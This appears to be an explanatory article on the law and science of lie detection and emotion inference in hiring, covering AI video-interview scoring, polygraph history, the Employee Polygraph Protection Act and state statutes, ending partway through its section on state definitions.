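# Legal limits on machine inference of honesty and mental states in employment

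## What it means for a machine to infer honesty or emotion

Machine inference of inner states is the use of a device or software to judge what a person feels or intends, or whether they are honest, from outward signs such as their face, voice or pulse. Employers have bought such tools for decades. The polygraph records breathing, cardiovascular activity and skin conductance while a person answers questions, and current software scores recorded job interviews. Lawmakers have responded with US federal and state statutes against lie detector tests, privacy statutes that govern the capture of faces and voices, an EU ban on inferring emotions at work and, in 2026, a ban in California. These laws regulate different parts of the same process, which a single job application can illustrate.

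Around January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job in Massachusetts with the pharmacy chain CVS, which had him answer questions on video using interview software from HireVue. In Baker's account, which Judge Saris summarised in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, such interviews include questions like "What does integrity mean to you?" and "What would you do if you saw someone cheating on a test?" HireVue sent the recordings to Affectiva, whose software analysed facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice, and CVS received a numerical "employability score" for each applicant. Baker also alleged that HireVue had advertised its ability to "screen out embellishers" and to spot an innate sense of integrity. No court tested this account, because the case settled in July 2024 (Jones Day, *Lie detector notice requirement spawns suits in Massachusetts*, 2024). The description of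 facial analysis may not apply to Baker's own interview, since *The Modern Lie Detector* (Hinkle, 2021) notes that HireVue announced in January 2021 that it would stop analysing faces.

### From a recording to a decision

Tools that infer honesty or emotion work in four steps. A camera, microphone or other sensor records a signal. Software then extracts features, which are numbers that describe the recording, such as how far the corners of the mouth rise, how the pitch of the voice changes, or how often the speaker uses certain words. A model trained on labeled examples maps those numbers to a label or score. Finally, the employer acts on the result.

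In the *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Baker's lawyers wrote that Affectiva used the Facial Action Coding System, a scheme associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman that divides expressions into 24 separate facial actions. They said HireVue used Affectiva's technology to track anger, fear, joy, contempt, smirks and other reactions, and drew conclusions about personality and "cultural fit" from these and other inputs.

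Each step of the inference can introduce errors, including the recording. For *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,876 video answers from 646 people who applied for a fictitious management traineeship, after dropping 51 recruits whose audio was corrupt. In real hiring, an applicant with a cheap microphone may get a bad score instead of being excluded from the data. Zhang and colleagues also warn that voice and face can reflect recording conditions or a passing mood instead of a stable personality.

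Feature extraction can be accurate and still mislead, because an exact measurement of a racing pulse does not identify its cause. The model may also have learned patterns that hold only in its developers' data. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that classifies written or transcribed statements as true or deceptive. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered its predicted accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average. The review also cites earlier work in which models that could detect deceptive opinions fell to chance level on deceptive intentions. Researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of the models on independent data.

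Giving a person the final decision may not correct a machine's errors. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises research finding that people tend to assume others are telling the truth and are poor at spotting lies, and that police experience does not help much. The study itself found that people wrongly reject AI judgments that confidently accuse someone of lying. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an otherwise accurate model perform worse, and others in which people relied too heavily on the software.

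Lawmakers can intervene at any of these points. A consent requirement for face scans applies to the recording. A ban on inferring emotions, such as the EU's, applies to the model's output. A legislature could also restrict only what the employer does with the score. Massachusetts intervenes earlier. Its statute forbids an employer even to request a lie detector test, so an employer can violate it before recording anything.

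### Statements, emotions and character

Vendors and researchers often treat three different targets as one. The narrowest is honesty about a particular statement. Loconte and colleagues adopt a definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone accept as true what the speaker knows to be false. A person who is mistaken is therefore not lying, and a truthful answer to one question does not guarantee a truthful answer to the next. Some questions have clear answers, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", but others do not. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council scientific review for the US government, gives the example of an employee who once carried a badly wrapped classified report outside a secure area for a minute. Asked about ever giving secrets to an unauthorised person, that employee might react strongly, while a colleague with the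 same lapse might not react at all.

A passing emotion, such as fear or irritation, may last seconds and is neither true nor false. It is evidence of lying only if liars in that setting feel something that honest people do not. The theory behind the polygraph is that lying causes psychological arousal, which causes bodily arousal, which the instrument measures. The National Research Council found the link between lying and arousal weak, because fear of a false accusation or anxiety about the test can produce the same bodily response.

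An inference can also concern a lasting trait or an intention. The HEXACO model of personality has six dimensions, including Honesty-Humility, which is defined by sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Someone who scores high on it can still lie on a particular occasion. An intention concerns future conduct, which is what an employer screening applicants usually cares about. For this kind of screening, the National Research Council could find no explicit, plausible theory connecting, for example, past drug use with later disclosure of secrets. It also knew of no study that had compared applicants' polygraph scores with their later misconduct.

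Software can combine inferences about emotion and honesty. *EMMR* (2026), a system for scoring personality from recorded interviews, uses emotion as an intermediate step towards trait scores that include Honesty-Humility. This may improve prediction, but it means that an applicant's bad mood on the day can affect an estimate of their character. The distinction between emotion and honesty also matters legally, since it is unclear whether a ban on inferring emotions covers an integrity score, or whether a lie detector statute covers software meant to detect boredom.

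### Measuring whether a tool works

To test whether a tool works, a researcher needs ground truth, an independent record of the facts to score its output against. Establishing ground truth for lies is possible but laborious. The researcher can show people an object and have some of them describe it falsely, or stage a mock crime. Loconte and colleagues found that only 36 of their 289 reports (12.46%) used tasks that allowed full verification. In a larger group of reports, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In another 75, researchers inferred whether people had lied, for instance from a judge's decision in a trial or from the impressions of onlookers, whose ability to detect lies is itself in doubt.

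Interviews that Zhang and colleagues collected show that the problem is worse for a trait. Trained psychologists rated each participant's Honesty-Humility, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match) with the participants' answers to a personality questionnaire. Professional recruiters separately rated integrity, and their absolute agreement was 0.324 on a scale that runs up to 1. The integrity ratings also moved so closely with the ratings for collegiality, adaptability, eagerness to develop and overall performance that a single underlying factor accounted for all five. The recruiters may largely have been rating how well the interview went. Zhang and colleagues defend the averaged ratings as ground truth for training AI models, which is reasonable for some purposes. But nobody observed whether the participants were honest, so a model that matched the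 ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' impressions.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures or predicts what it is claimed to. The National Research Council distinguishes criterion validity, the match between results and ground truth, from construct validity, the support for the theory of why the test works. Construct validity matters when an employer wants to use a test on people or in settings that no study has covered. Reliability means only that repeated tests give the same result, so a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable even though its readings are wrong.

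Criterion validity comes down to a few rates. Sensitivity is the share of people who have the state (liars, say) whom the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the state whom it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of the tested group who have the state at all. None of these is what an employer holding a flagged application wants to know, which is the predictive value: the share of flagged people who really have the state. In words, it is the number of people whom the test flags correctly divided by the number whom it flags in total. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

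predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The main problem is the base rate, meaning how common deception is among the people tested. The National Research Council imagined a test more accurate than it believed the polygraph to be, and calculated its results for different groups of 10,000 people. The first two rows below use the same test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%.

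| Group of 10,000 | Base rate | People flagged | Flagged correctly | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal suspects, 5,000 guilty | 50% | 4,800 | 4,000 | 83% |
| Employees, 10 of them spies | 0.1% | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Same employees, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 41 | 2 | 4.9% |

The last row shows the effect of raising the threshold, the score at which the test counts someone as deceptive. Nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council stresses that where to set the threshold is a policy choice, and that better measurement does not remove the need to make it.

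Job applicants probably fall somewhere between these groups. Loconte and colleagues put the average accuracy of software that judges statements at 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose a tool catches 74.4% of liars and clears 74.4% of honest people, and one applicant in ten lies. Its predictive value is then about 24%, so roughly three out of four flagged applicants told the truth. Accuracy alone can be misleading, since a "test" that passed all 10,000 employees in the earlier example would be right 99.9% of the time while catching no one.

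Physicians also get this wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight medical problems that required the predictive value. Between 65% and 93% of participants answered each problem incorrectly, often with some confidence. There is little reason to expect hiring managers to do better with a score whose error rates they may never have seen.

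### What a law can regulate and how much a ruling settles

A legislature can define such tools by their purpose, the data they take, what they infer, or whether they work. The Massachusetts statute mainly uses purpose. It covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used for "purporting to assist in" detecting deception or for giving an opinion on a person's honesty. Because of the word "purporting", the definition covers a device whether or not it is accurate.

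Biometric privacy statutes instead apply according to the kind of data used. They cover, broadly, data drawn from a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a gait, though the exact definition varies by law. Software that reads only a typed transcript may therefore fall outside such a statute but still be covered by the Massachusetts one. This matters in practice because words seem to carry much of the useful signal. When Zhang and colleagues compared methods of predicting the psychologists' Honesty-Humility ratings, the best text-only method had about half the squared error of the best method that used sound or images alone.

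These laws also differ in their legal force and in who can enforce them. A statute binds employers and courts unless a court strikes it down or the legislature changes it. An EU regulation such as the AI Act has similar force and applies directly in every member state. An agency rule is also binding, but courts can set it aside if it exceeds the powers a statute grants the agency. Agency guidance only explains how officials read the law. Some statutes leave enforcement to officials, while others give the affected person a right to sue, called a private right of action. Massachusetts gives this right to anyone "aggrieved" by a violation, with triple damages for lost wages.

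Many court decisions on AI hiring tools are rulings on motions to dismiss, and readers easily overestimate them. A defendant files this motion to try to end a US lawsuit at the start. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. In Baker's case, CVS did not contest at that stage that the interview could count as a lie detector test. It argued that applicants had no right to sue over the lack of a lie detector notice in the application form, and that Baker had suffered no real injury. Judge Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024, but did not decide whether HireVue's software detects lies.

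A ruling for the employer can be just as narrow. The case report *Employment* (2025) quotes a ruling on a similar claim against the bank JPMorgan, in which the judge called the lie detector allegations "wholly conclusory" and dismissed them. The complaint contained no facts suggesting that JPMorgan used its HireVue interviews to detect lies rather than for one of many lawful purposes. Another applicant with better evidence of the employer's purpose could bring the same claim, and a trial judge's ruling of this kind does not bind other judges.

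## Polygraph screening at work before 1988

Legislators wrote the US lie detector laws behind these lawsuits mainly in response to the polygraph. By one estimate, employers in the mid-1980s gave polygraph tests to two million people a year, most of them job applicants. By then, federal and state lawmakers had argued for two decades over whether the tests worked and whether employers should be free to require them.

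### How an examination worked

A polygraph records breathing through tubes around the chest and abdomen, cardiovascular activity through a blood pressure cuff on the upper arm, and sweat through electrodes on the fingers that measure how well the skin conducts electricity. Pens draw these measurements on a moving chart. The chart alone cannot reveal a lie, because no known bodily response is unique to lying. The examiner has to compare a person's reactions to different kinds of question, as the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, explained in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983).

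A full examination took one to three hours, most of it spent talking. In an interview before the test, the examiner went over the questions and tried to persuade the subject that the machine would expose any lie. Many examiners added a demonstration in which the subject picked a card and the examiner identified it from the chart. Some secretly marked the cards to make sure they named the right one, though federal agencies did not. The aim was to reassure truthful people and frighten liars. The examiner then asked a short set of questions, leaving 15 to 20 seconds between them, and usually repeated the set several times.

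For investigations of a specific incident, most examiners used the comparison question technique, which documents of the time call the control question technique. Suppose $750 has disappeared from an office. The relevant question is "Did you take the $750?" The comparison question is deliberately vague and might ask whether the person ever stole from any employer before turning 25. Almost everyone has done something of the kind, but the examiner steers the subject towards answering "No". In theory, an innocent person worries more about the comparison question, while a thief worries more about the relevant one. If the subject admits to taking pencils home, the examiner dismisses this and rewords the question to begin "Other than what we have discussed". Examiners who trained at the US Army's school also stopped subjects from confessing too much, since someone with a clear conscience would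 no longer worry about the question.

The examiner Backster devised a numerical way to score polygraph tests. For each bodily measure, the examiner compares the reaction to a relevant question with the reaction to the comparison question before it, and gives a plus if the comparison question produced the stronger reaction or a minus if the relevant question did. A total above one cutoff means "truthful", a total below another means "deceptive", and anything in between is inconclusive. Examiners at the private firm John E. Reid & Associates instead made an overall judgment that also considered behaviour. They treated evasive answers and complaints that a physical disability would spoil the recording as signs of lying, so mentioning a real illness could count against an applicant.

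The most common theory is that this works because liars fear detection, so the polygraph measures fear and the examiner infers the lie. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, in *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), accepted that the instrument recorded bodily changes accurately, but noted that anger, anxiety, surprise, shame, embarrassment and resentment can cause the same changes. Comparison questions solve part of this problem, because someone who is nervous throughout will react to both kinds of question, but they do not account for the fear of a false accusation. An honest cashier who could lose a job over the $750 has good reason to react more strongly to that question than to one about their youth.

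### Screening without an incident

An employer screening applicants has no specific incident to ask about, such as a missing $750. Examiners therefore mostly used an older method, the relevant-irrelevant technique, which mixes relevant questions with neutral ones such as "Is today Tuesday?" and treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of lying. Honest people can easily tell which questions are relevant and may react to them too. Examiners also compared reactions to the different relevant questions, assuming that an applicant would lie about only a few.

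The Office of Technology Assessment reprinted one commercial firm's list of questions, which covered theft from past employers and drug sales, but also traffic citations. It included whether the applicant wanted the job "for any reason other than legitimate employment". Questions for a supermarket's employees covered whether they intended to stay and whether a particular person at the store was damaging merchandise through carelessness. In the 1970s the brewer Coors used polygraph screening to keep out would-be saboteurs, and according to Hinkle it also asked applicants about their sexual preferences and how often they changed their underwear.

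Many workplace tests were far shorter than a full examination, often lasting no more than 15 minutes. The lawyer F. Lee Bailey, a well-known advocate of the polygraph, told senators that such sessions should not be called polygraph tests and that a proper one took several hours.

### How many people employers tested

Nobody kept an official count of private-sector polygraph tests. *Polygraph Testing* (McCallion, Congressional Research Service, 1987) cited a press estimate of about two million in 1985, three times as many as in 1975. Roughly three-quarters of the people tested were applicants. *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry* (Liddicoat, 1985) gave a New York Civil Liberties Union estimate of half a million a year, taken from a February 1983 newspaper article. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because the first implies nearly 700,000 tests as early as 1975. By comparison,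 federal agencies other than the CIA reported 22,597 examinations in 1982.

About half of all retail companies reportedly used the polygraph. It was less common among the largest firms. A 1978 survey that Hinkle cites found that a quarter of major corporations used it regularly, and the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' trade body, claimed that about 30% of the Fortune 500 used it. Trade associations for grocers, chain drug stores, securities firms, tire dealers and vending machine operators sent statements to a 1987 House hearing on the subject.

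Polygraph tests appealed to employers partly because, according to Liddicoat, they were cheaper than extensive background searches. The saving was probably greatest for employers who filled many low-paid jobs with high turnover, where a long investigation of each applicant would be hard to justify.

Vendors also marketed other devices as lie detectors, including the voice stress analyser and the psychological stress evaluator. Voice stress analysis looks for "microtremors" in speech that supposedly reveal the strain of lying, so it needs no cuff or electrodes. It shares the polygraph's basic weakness, since an honest speaker may also be under stress. In a field test that the National Institute of Justice described in 2008, it detected only 15% of lies about drug use.

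### The 1983 review of the evidence

The most thorough review of polygraph research in this period was about government employees. The House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment for the review in February 1983, as the Reagan administration moved to test more federal workers for leaks and security clearances. Many of the review's findings applied equally to private employers, who used the same instrument and similar questions.

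Six earlier reviews of polygraph research had put average accuracy anywhere from 64% to 98%. The Office of Technology Assessment gathered its own set of 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards, all using the comparison question technique on specific incidents. Ten were field studies of real examinations, and the other 14 were simulations, mostly with college students as subjects. The final chapter of its review, *Conclusions*, gives these averages, with the range across studies in brackets.

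| Result | Field studies | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people found deceptive | 86.3% (70.6–98.6) | 63.7% (35.4–100) |
| Guilty people found truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4) | 10.4% (0–28.7) |
| Innocent people found truthful | 76% (12.5–94.1) | 57.9% (32–91) |
| Innocent people found deceptive | 19.1% (0–75) | 14.1% (2–50.7) |

The simulations look much worse mainly because about a quarter of their results were inconclusive, and the agency counted those as failures. A rough calculation from the averages that excludes them gives similar figures for both groups of studies, with the test identifying nearly nine in ten guilty people and clearing about eight in ten innocent ones.

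The variation between studies is a bigger problem than their average results. In one field study the test cleared only one innocent person in eight. It is also hard to establish in field studies who actually lied. Some relied on confessions, but examiners usually press for a confession only after someone fails the test. A liar who passes is unlikely to confess later, so these cases tend to be missing from the data, which can make the test look more accurate than it is. The agency concluded that in criminal investigations the polygraph did better than chance, but with error rates "that could be considered significant".

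The reviewing agency found only four studies directly relevant to screening, and none showed that screening worked. A 1975 study found that different examiners read the charts consistently, which is evidence of reliability but not of validity. In a 1981 study, polygraph testing detected 75% of deceptive responses, but the subjects were students and the format was unlike a real screening test. The third was a survey in which intelligence agencies rated the polygraph their most productive tool for background checks, but it did not measure the polygraph's accuracy. The fourth, a Defense Department study, raised more questions than it answered, in the reviewing agency's view. The CIA said it had classified research supporting its own testing, but the reviewing agency did not examine that research.

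Missing evidence does not prove that screening fails, but the low rate of guilt among the employees screened also counted against the polygraph. The agency calculated that if one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets, a test that is right 95% of the time will flag about 50 innocent colleagues as well.

### State bans and their gaps

By 1985, before Congress acted, 32 states had restricted employers' use of the polygraph, according to Liddicoat. Eleven banned such testing and 21 only required that it be voluntary. Massachusetts had one of the strictest laws, which an arbitrator in a 1978 dispute at the security company Brink's read as ruling out any use of polygraph evidence. In Maryland, which prohibited only mandatory tests, another arbitrator accepted test results because the employee had taken the test voluntarily.

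A worker's rights could depend on state law. In Pennsylvania, which limited polygraph testing by statute, a federal appeals court allowed a discharged Radio Shack employee to sue despite having signed a release. Missouri had no such statute, and its court of appeals held that a hospital could fire an employee for refusing to sign a release.

Employers could also work around the stricter laws. One man told senators that he had applied for a sales job in Maryland and declined the polygraph. The company said it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where the test was compulsory. He then took it in Maryland, from a Virginia examiner. In a Pennsylvania case, a court found no violation when an employer handed a theft investigation to the police, who gave the test.

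The Department of Justice told Congress that it "vigorously opposes federalizing the law in this area". It argued that regulating the polygraph had always been the states' responsibility, and that 34 states and the District of Columbia already had statutes on polygraph or other honesty tests. But the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources found that states often failed to enforce these laws.

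### The argument in Congress

Employers defended polygraph screening mainly as a way to reduce theft. The Commerce Department estimated that employees stole $40 billion to $50 billion a year, and Representative Steve Gunderson put the retail industry's losses at $10 billion in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force* (1987). Economists whom Hinkle cites gave a more conservative estimate of $15 billion to $25 billion. None of these figures show that the polygraph reduced theft. The Senate committee saw no evidence that businesses lost more in states that banned testing, but this was weak evidence too, because nobody seems to have studied the comparison properly.

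Supporters also said that the tests deterred theft and produced confessions. One examiner called the polygraph "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod". The tests may well have had these effects, but a machine that measured nothing could have the same effects on people who believed in it. Opponents objected to this use of fear.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about accuracy. Some companies rated the polygraph as high as 95% accurate and said they treated the result as only one piece of evidence. David Raskin, a psychologist who put its accuracy in criminal investigations at 90%, had told senators in the 1970s that in employment it might be "no better than flipping a coin". Edward Katkin, speaking for the American Psychological Association, gave the example of a test that was 85% accurate, used on 1,000 employees of whom 10% were dishonest. It would correctly flag 85 people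 and wrongly flag 135, so 61% of those accused would be innocent.

Another witness calculated that the tests labeled at least 400,000 honest workers as deceptive each year. That is about a fifth of two million, close to the average false positive rate in the field studies of criminal cases. No one had measured the rate in workplace screening, so the true number could have been much higher or lower. The Senate committee estimated that its bill would save 100,000 to 300,000 people a year from wrongly losing a job opportunity.

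Unions and civil liberties groups also objected to the tests for reasons other than accuracy. A criminal suspect could refuse a polygraph, but a worker who refused might lose the job. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the tests violated constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. Those protections restrict the government but generally not private companies, so most workers needed a statute. But most of the bills exempted government employers. Gunderson, who supported some regulation, saw "a bit of hypocrisy" in banning the polygraph in private firms while allowing it in public agencies.

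In November 1987 the House voted 254 to 158 for a ban on private-sector testing that exempted two industries. The Senate committee's bill instead prohibited screening of applicants and random testing of employees, for which the committee found no evidence of validity, but allowed polygraph tests under strict conditions when an employer was investigating a specific loss. This exception did not extend to voice stress analysers or other devices, and the bill defined lie detectors broadly enough to include devices invented later. The bill did not cover written psychological tests because senators had heard few complaints about them.

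Several trade groups that had opposed the House bill, including those of bankers and retailers, backed this version. The American Polygraph Association (1988) traced the resulting law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, to more than 25 years of federal bills and hearings. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the law eliminated 85% of the tests then in use, the same share the Senate committee had attributed to applicant screening and random testing.

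## The Employee Polygraph Protection Act and state lie detector laws

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act became law on June 27, 1988 and took effect that December. Despite its name, it bans every kind of lie detector in most private workplaces. It allows some employers to use the polygraph, but no other lie detector, under detailed conditions.

### What counts as a lie detector

The Act names the polygraph, deceptograph, voice stress analyser and psychological stress evaluator. It also covers "any other similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)" that is used, or whose results are used, to give a "diagnostic opinion" on a person's honesty. Congress had not changed the list as of the 2024 edition of the US Code (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Definitions*, 2024).

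The definition does not depend on accuracy, so the ban applies whether or not a device works. The difficult word is "similar", which the Act does not define. A device could be similar to the four on the list because it also measures bodily reactions or because it serves the same purpose. Software that judges honesty from facial movements arguably meets both criteria, while software that judges it from a typed transcript meets only the second.

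The Act defines "polygraph" much more narrowly than "lie detector". The instrument must record cardiovascular, respiratory and skin conductance patterns "continuously, visually, permanently, and simultaneously". A device that tracks only pulse and sweat is therefore not a polygraph, though an employer who used it to judge honesty would probably still be using a lie detector.

### What employers may not do

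An employer may not "require, request, suggest, or cause" an employee or applicant to take a lie detector test, directly or indirectly. This ban goes further than the 21 state laws that, by 1985, required only that tests be voluntary. Employers also may not use or ask about the results of a test that someone else gave, or punish people for refusing a test, for their results, or for filing a complaint or testifying. Workers cannot sign these rights away, except in a written settlement of a pending case.

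The Labor Department's rules, in eCFR's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), extend the ban to recruiting firms and employment agencies that refer people to employers. An examiner hired only to give polygraph tests ordinarily does not count as an employer. By analogy, a company that only scores interviews for an employer might not count either, which would leave the employer responsible for any violation.

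The Secretary of Labor can seek court orders and impose fines of up to $26,262, which is the Act's original $10,000 maximum adjusted for inflation. Workers and applicants can also sue in federal or state court within three years, for themselves and for others in the same position. A court can order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote them and to pay lost wages. But the Act sets no minimum award, so an applicant who cannot show that the test cost them the job may have little to claim. The court may also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, so a worker or applicant who loses may have to pay the employer's.

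### The exemptions

The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, so it leaves them free to test their own staff. Representative Gunderson had complained of this "hypocrisy" before the exemption became law. The federal government may also test some private workers for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes, including employees of Defense Department contractors, and outside experts and contractors' staff with access to top secret information. The contractors themselves may not give these tests.

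The exemption that matters to most private employers covers investigations of a loss such as theft, embezzlement or sabotage. The employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a "reasonable suspicion" that the employee was involved. The employer must give the employee a signed statement describing the loss, the access and the grounds for suspicion at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays.

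The Labor Department reads these conditions strictly. Frequent losses from a warehouse do not justify a test, even in an unusually bad month, because the employer has not identified a specific incident. The business itself must suffer the loss, so one employee stealing from another does not count. Opportunity alone does not establish suspicion either. For example, if an employee is authorized to open a safe from 9 a.m. to put a piece of jewelry on display, but a witness sees the employee open it at 7:30 and the piece disappears, the early opening may justify suspicion. If the employer had asked for the jewelry at 7:30, opening the safe would not justify suspicion unless nobody else could have opened it and the employer had ruled out a break-in.

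Security companies may use the polygraph to screen applicants who would guard important facilities or assets such as currency. A company qualifies only if at least half of its revenue comes from security services, so a power company that employs its own guards does not qualify. The rules list nuclear plants, water supplies and large enclosed shopping malls among the important facilities.

Drug manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies also have an exemption if the Drug Enforcement Administration has authorised them to handle controlled substances. They may screen applicants who would have direct access to the drugs. They may also test current employees during an investigation, without reasonable suspicion of the person tested. A drugstore may test everyone who had access to stolen Valium, for example, but after a theft of cosmetics it would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply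 to other employers.

Congress set many of the conditions for these private-sector tests in response to complaints about testing in the 1980s. An examiner may not give more than five tests a day, and each must last at least 90 minutes, which rules out the 15-minute sessions that F. Lee Bailey had described to senators. Examiners may not ask about religion, politics, opinions on race, sexual behaviour or unions. The person being tested must see all the questions in writing beforehand and may stop at any time. The test may not go ahead if a doctor provides written evidence that an illness or treatment might distort the person's reactions. The examiner may not recommend whether to hire or fire anyone. Before acting on the result, the employer must interview the person again and hand over the examiner's conclusions and a copy of the charts.

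In a theft investigation, an employer may not dismiss someone for failing or refusing a test without "additional supporting evidence". This protection is weaker than it looks because the evidence of access and reasonable suspicion that the employer needed before requesting the test counts as additional evidence, as does anything the employee admits during the test. An employer that followed the rules for requesting the test will therefore already have enough evidence to dismiss someone who fails. Security and drug companies may not base an employment decision solely on the test result.

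### Whether the exemptions imply that the polygraph works

The exemptions for private employers cover only polygraph tests. A shop investigating a theft may ask a suspect to take one if it completes the required paperwork, but it may not use a voice stress analyser, even if the suspect asks for it. This could suggest that Congress thought only the polygraph worked.

The evidence for the polygraph was better in investigations of specific incidents than in screening, and requiring reasonable suspicion makes the results more informative because it raises the share of tested employees who are guilty. The National Research Council's example uses an imaginary test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 16% of honest people. If three in ten of the suspects an employer tests are guilty, about 68% of those who fail will be guilty. If a drugstore tests 20 employees because one of them stole Valium,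 the figure falls to about 21%.

But Congress allowed the drugstore's test as well. It also let security and drug companies screen applicants, although the Senate committee had found no evidence that screening was valid. The exemptions for intelligence work let the federal government use "any lie detector test", including devices that private employers may not use. In his dissent in *Darryl N. Veazey v. Communications & Cable of Chicago, Inc* (1999), federal appeals judge Manion noted that Congress had made the exemptions "despite believing that polygraphs were unreliable".

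Manion's reading seems to me only partly right, because Congress may have thought the polygraph unreliable for screening but useful in an investigation. The exemptions correspond more closely to the harm a dishonest employee could do with access to drugs, money or secrets than to the evidence on the polygraph's accuracy. The Act does not require anyone to prove that a test is accurate. Its technical standards cover what the polygraph records and who operates it. The examiner needs a licence where the state requires one, and a $50,000 bond or equivalent insurance.

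### Written tests, voice analysis and bluffs

The Labor Department's rules exclude written and oral "honesty" tests from the definition of a lie detector, whether or not a machine scores them. The rules also exclude handwriting analysis and medical tests for drugs and alcohol. Employers took advantage of the exclusion for honesty tests. According to Hinkle, written honesty tests became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s as a replacement for the polygraph, though their accuracy was also disputed. Some included direct questions such as "How often do you tell the truth?" Others used true-or-false statements that concealed the test's purpose, such as "I like to take chances."

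An employer may have a computer score an applicant's written answer to a question about honesty, but may not judge the same answer given aloud by the stress in the applicant's voice. The law is less clear on software that analyses only the words of a spoken interview, because the employer could argue that it is an oral honesty test scored by machine.

The rules under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act treat any system that uses voice stress analysis as a lie detector, whether or not it gives an opinion on honesty. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the ban by reporting "stress" and leaving the employer to draw the conclusion. No equivalent rule covers faces or eye movements, so for those the employer's purpose still matters. It is unclear whether software that infers enthusiasm or anger from the voice performs voice stress analysis.

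The Labor Department also prohibits employers from pretending to use a polygraph, leaving one in the room during an interrogation, or suggesting that one might be used. This stops employers from using the machine merely to frighten people into confessing.

Some employers had avoided state laws by leaving the test to the police. Under the federal rules, employers may still report a theft and let officers test a suspect on the premises or during working hours. They may not pay for the test, give it at the police's request or receive its results.

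### *Veazey* and the tape recorder

The case in which Manion dissented concerned a tape recorder, which people would not ordinarily call a lie detector. In the fall of 1996, LaSalle Telecommunications suspected Darryl Veazey, a dispatcher, of leaving an anonymous threat on a colleague's voicemail. Veazey denied it. Managers asked him to record himself reading a transcript of the threat. He refused because he found the message offensive and worried about what they would do with the tape, but he offered to record himself reading something else. The company suspended him without pay and, after he refused again three days later, fired him for insubordination.

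Veazey sued under the Act, and the trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the recording was not a lie detector test. The Seventh Circuit (1999), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed. The majority relied mainly on the part of the definition that covers devices "the results of which are used" to judge honesty. A tape recorder produces a recording that an employer can run through a voice stress analyser, and LaSalle conceded that people often did this. The judges also worried that an employer could otherwise evade the Act by taping an ordinary interview and analysing it afterwards. They noted that the members of Congress who negotiated the final bill had wanted the ban "construed broadly".

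The court decided only that Veazey's claim could go ahead, because his complaint did not rule out that LaSalle planned to analyse the tape. Under the ruling, a tape recorder is not a lie detector unless someone uses it with another device that helps to judge truthfulness, and an employer may compare two recordings to find out whether the same person is speaking.

Manion objected that Veazey had never alleged any such plan. He compared the recording to a urine sample, which can show that someone who denies taking drugs is lying, although the laboratory's equipment is not a lie detector. He also noted that Veazey was supposed to read out a transcript, so the tape would contain no statement of his own for an analyser to test. The majority's reasoning contains no good answer to this on the facts. Veazey benefited from a lenient standard that required only a short, plain statement of the claim,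 whereas the judge who dismissed the claim against JPMorgan expected more.

A camera or phone that records a job interview is in much the same position as the tape recorder in *Veazey*. The device is lawful by itself, but may become part of a lie detector if the employer analyses the recording for signs of dishonesty. The decision does not settle whether the analysing software is a "similar device".

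Manion would have read that phrase narrowly. He applied the principle that a general term after a list of examples covers only things like them, and he took the Act to ban devices that determine whether particular answers are true, "and nothing more". On this reading, the Act might not cover an integrity score, which describes a person's character. There is some reason to doubt this, because the Act refers to the honesty "of an individual" and not of a statement.

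Federal officials have taken a broader view of the Act. In April 2024 the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division issued guidance to its field staff, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman 2024). According to the law firm Ogletree, it warns that employers may violate the Act if they use AI to detect lies from "eye measurements, voice analysis, micro-expressions, or other body movements". Hinkle had argued in 2021 that interview software that reads faces and voices violates the Act. Lawyers at Venable wrote in *Lies, Damned Lies, and AI* (2024) that it was unclear whether courts would accept such arguments. The guidance does not bind judges, and its warning covers software that claims to detect lies, a claim many vendors now avoid.

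### Three state definitions

The federal Act sets a minimum. States may keep or pass stricter laws, and union contracts may be stricter too. In a state that bans the polygraph completely, for example, a private employer cannot rely on the federal exemption for theft investigations. Legislators in Massachusetts, New York and California have defined the problem in quite different ways.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 19B* applies to any test that purports to help detect lies or judge honesty, including the written tests that the federal rules leave out. It does not use the word "similar", so software need not resemble a polygraph to be covered.

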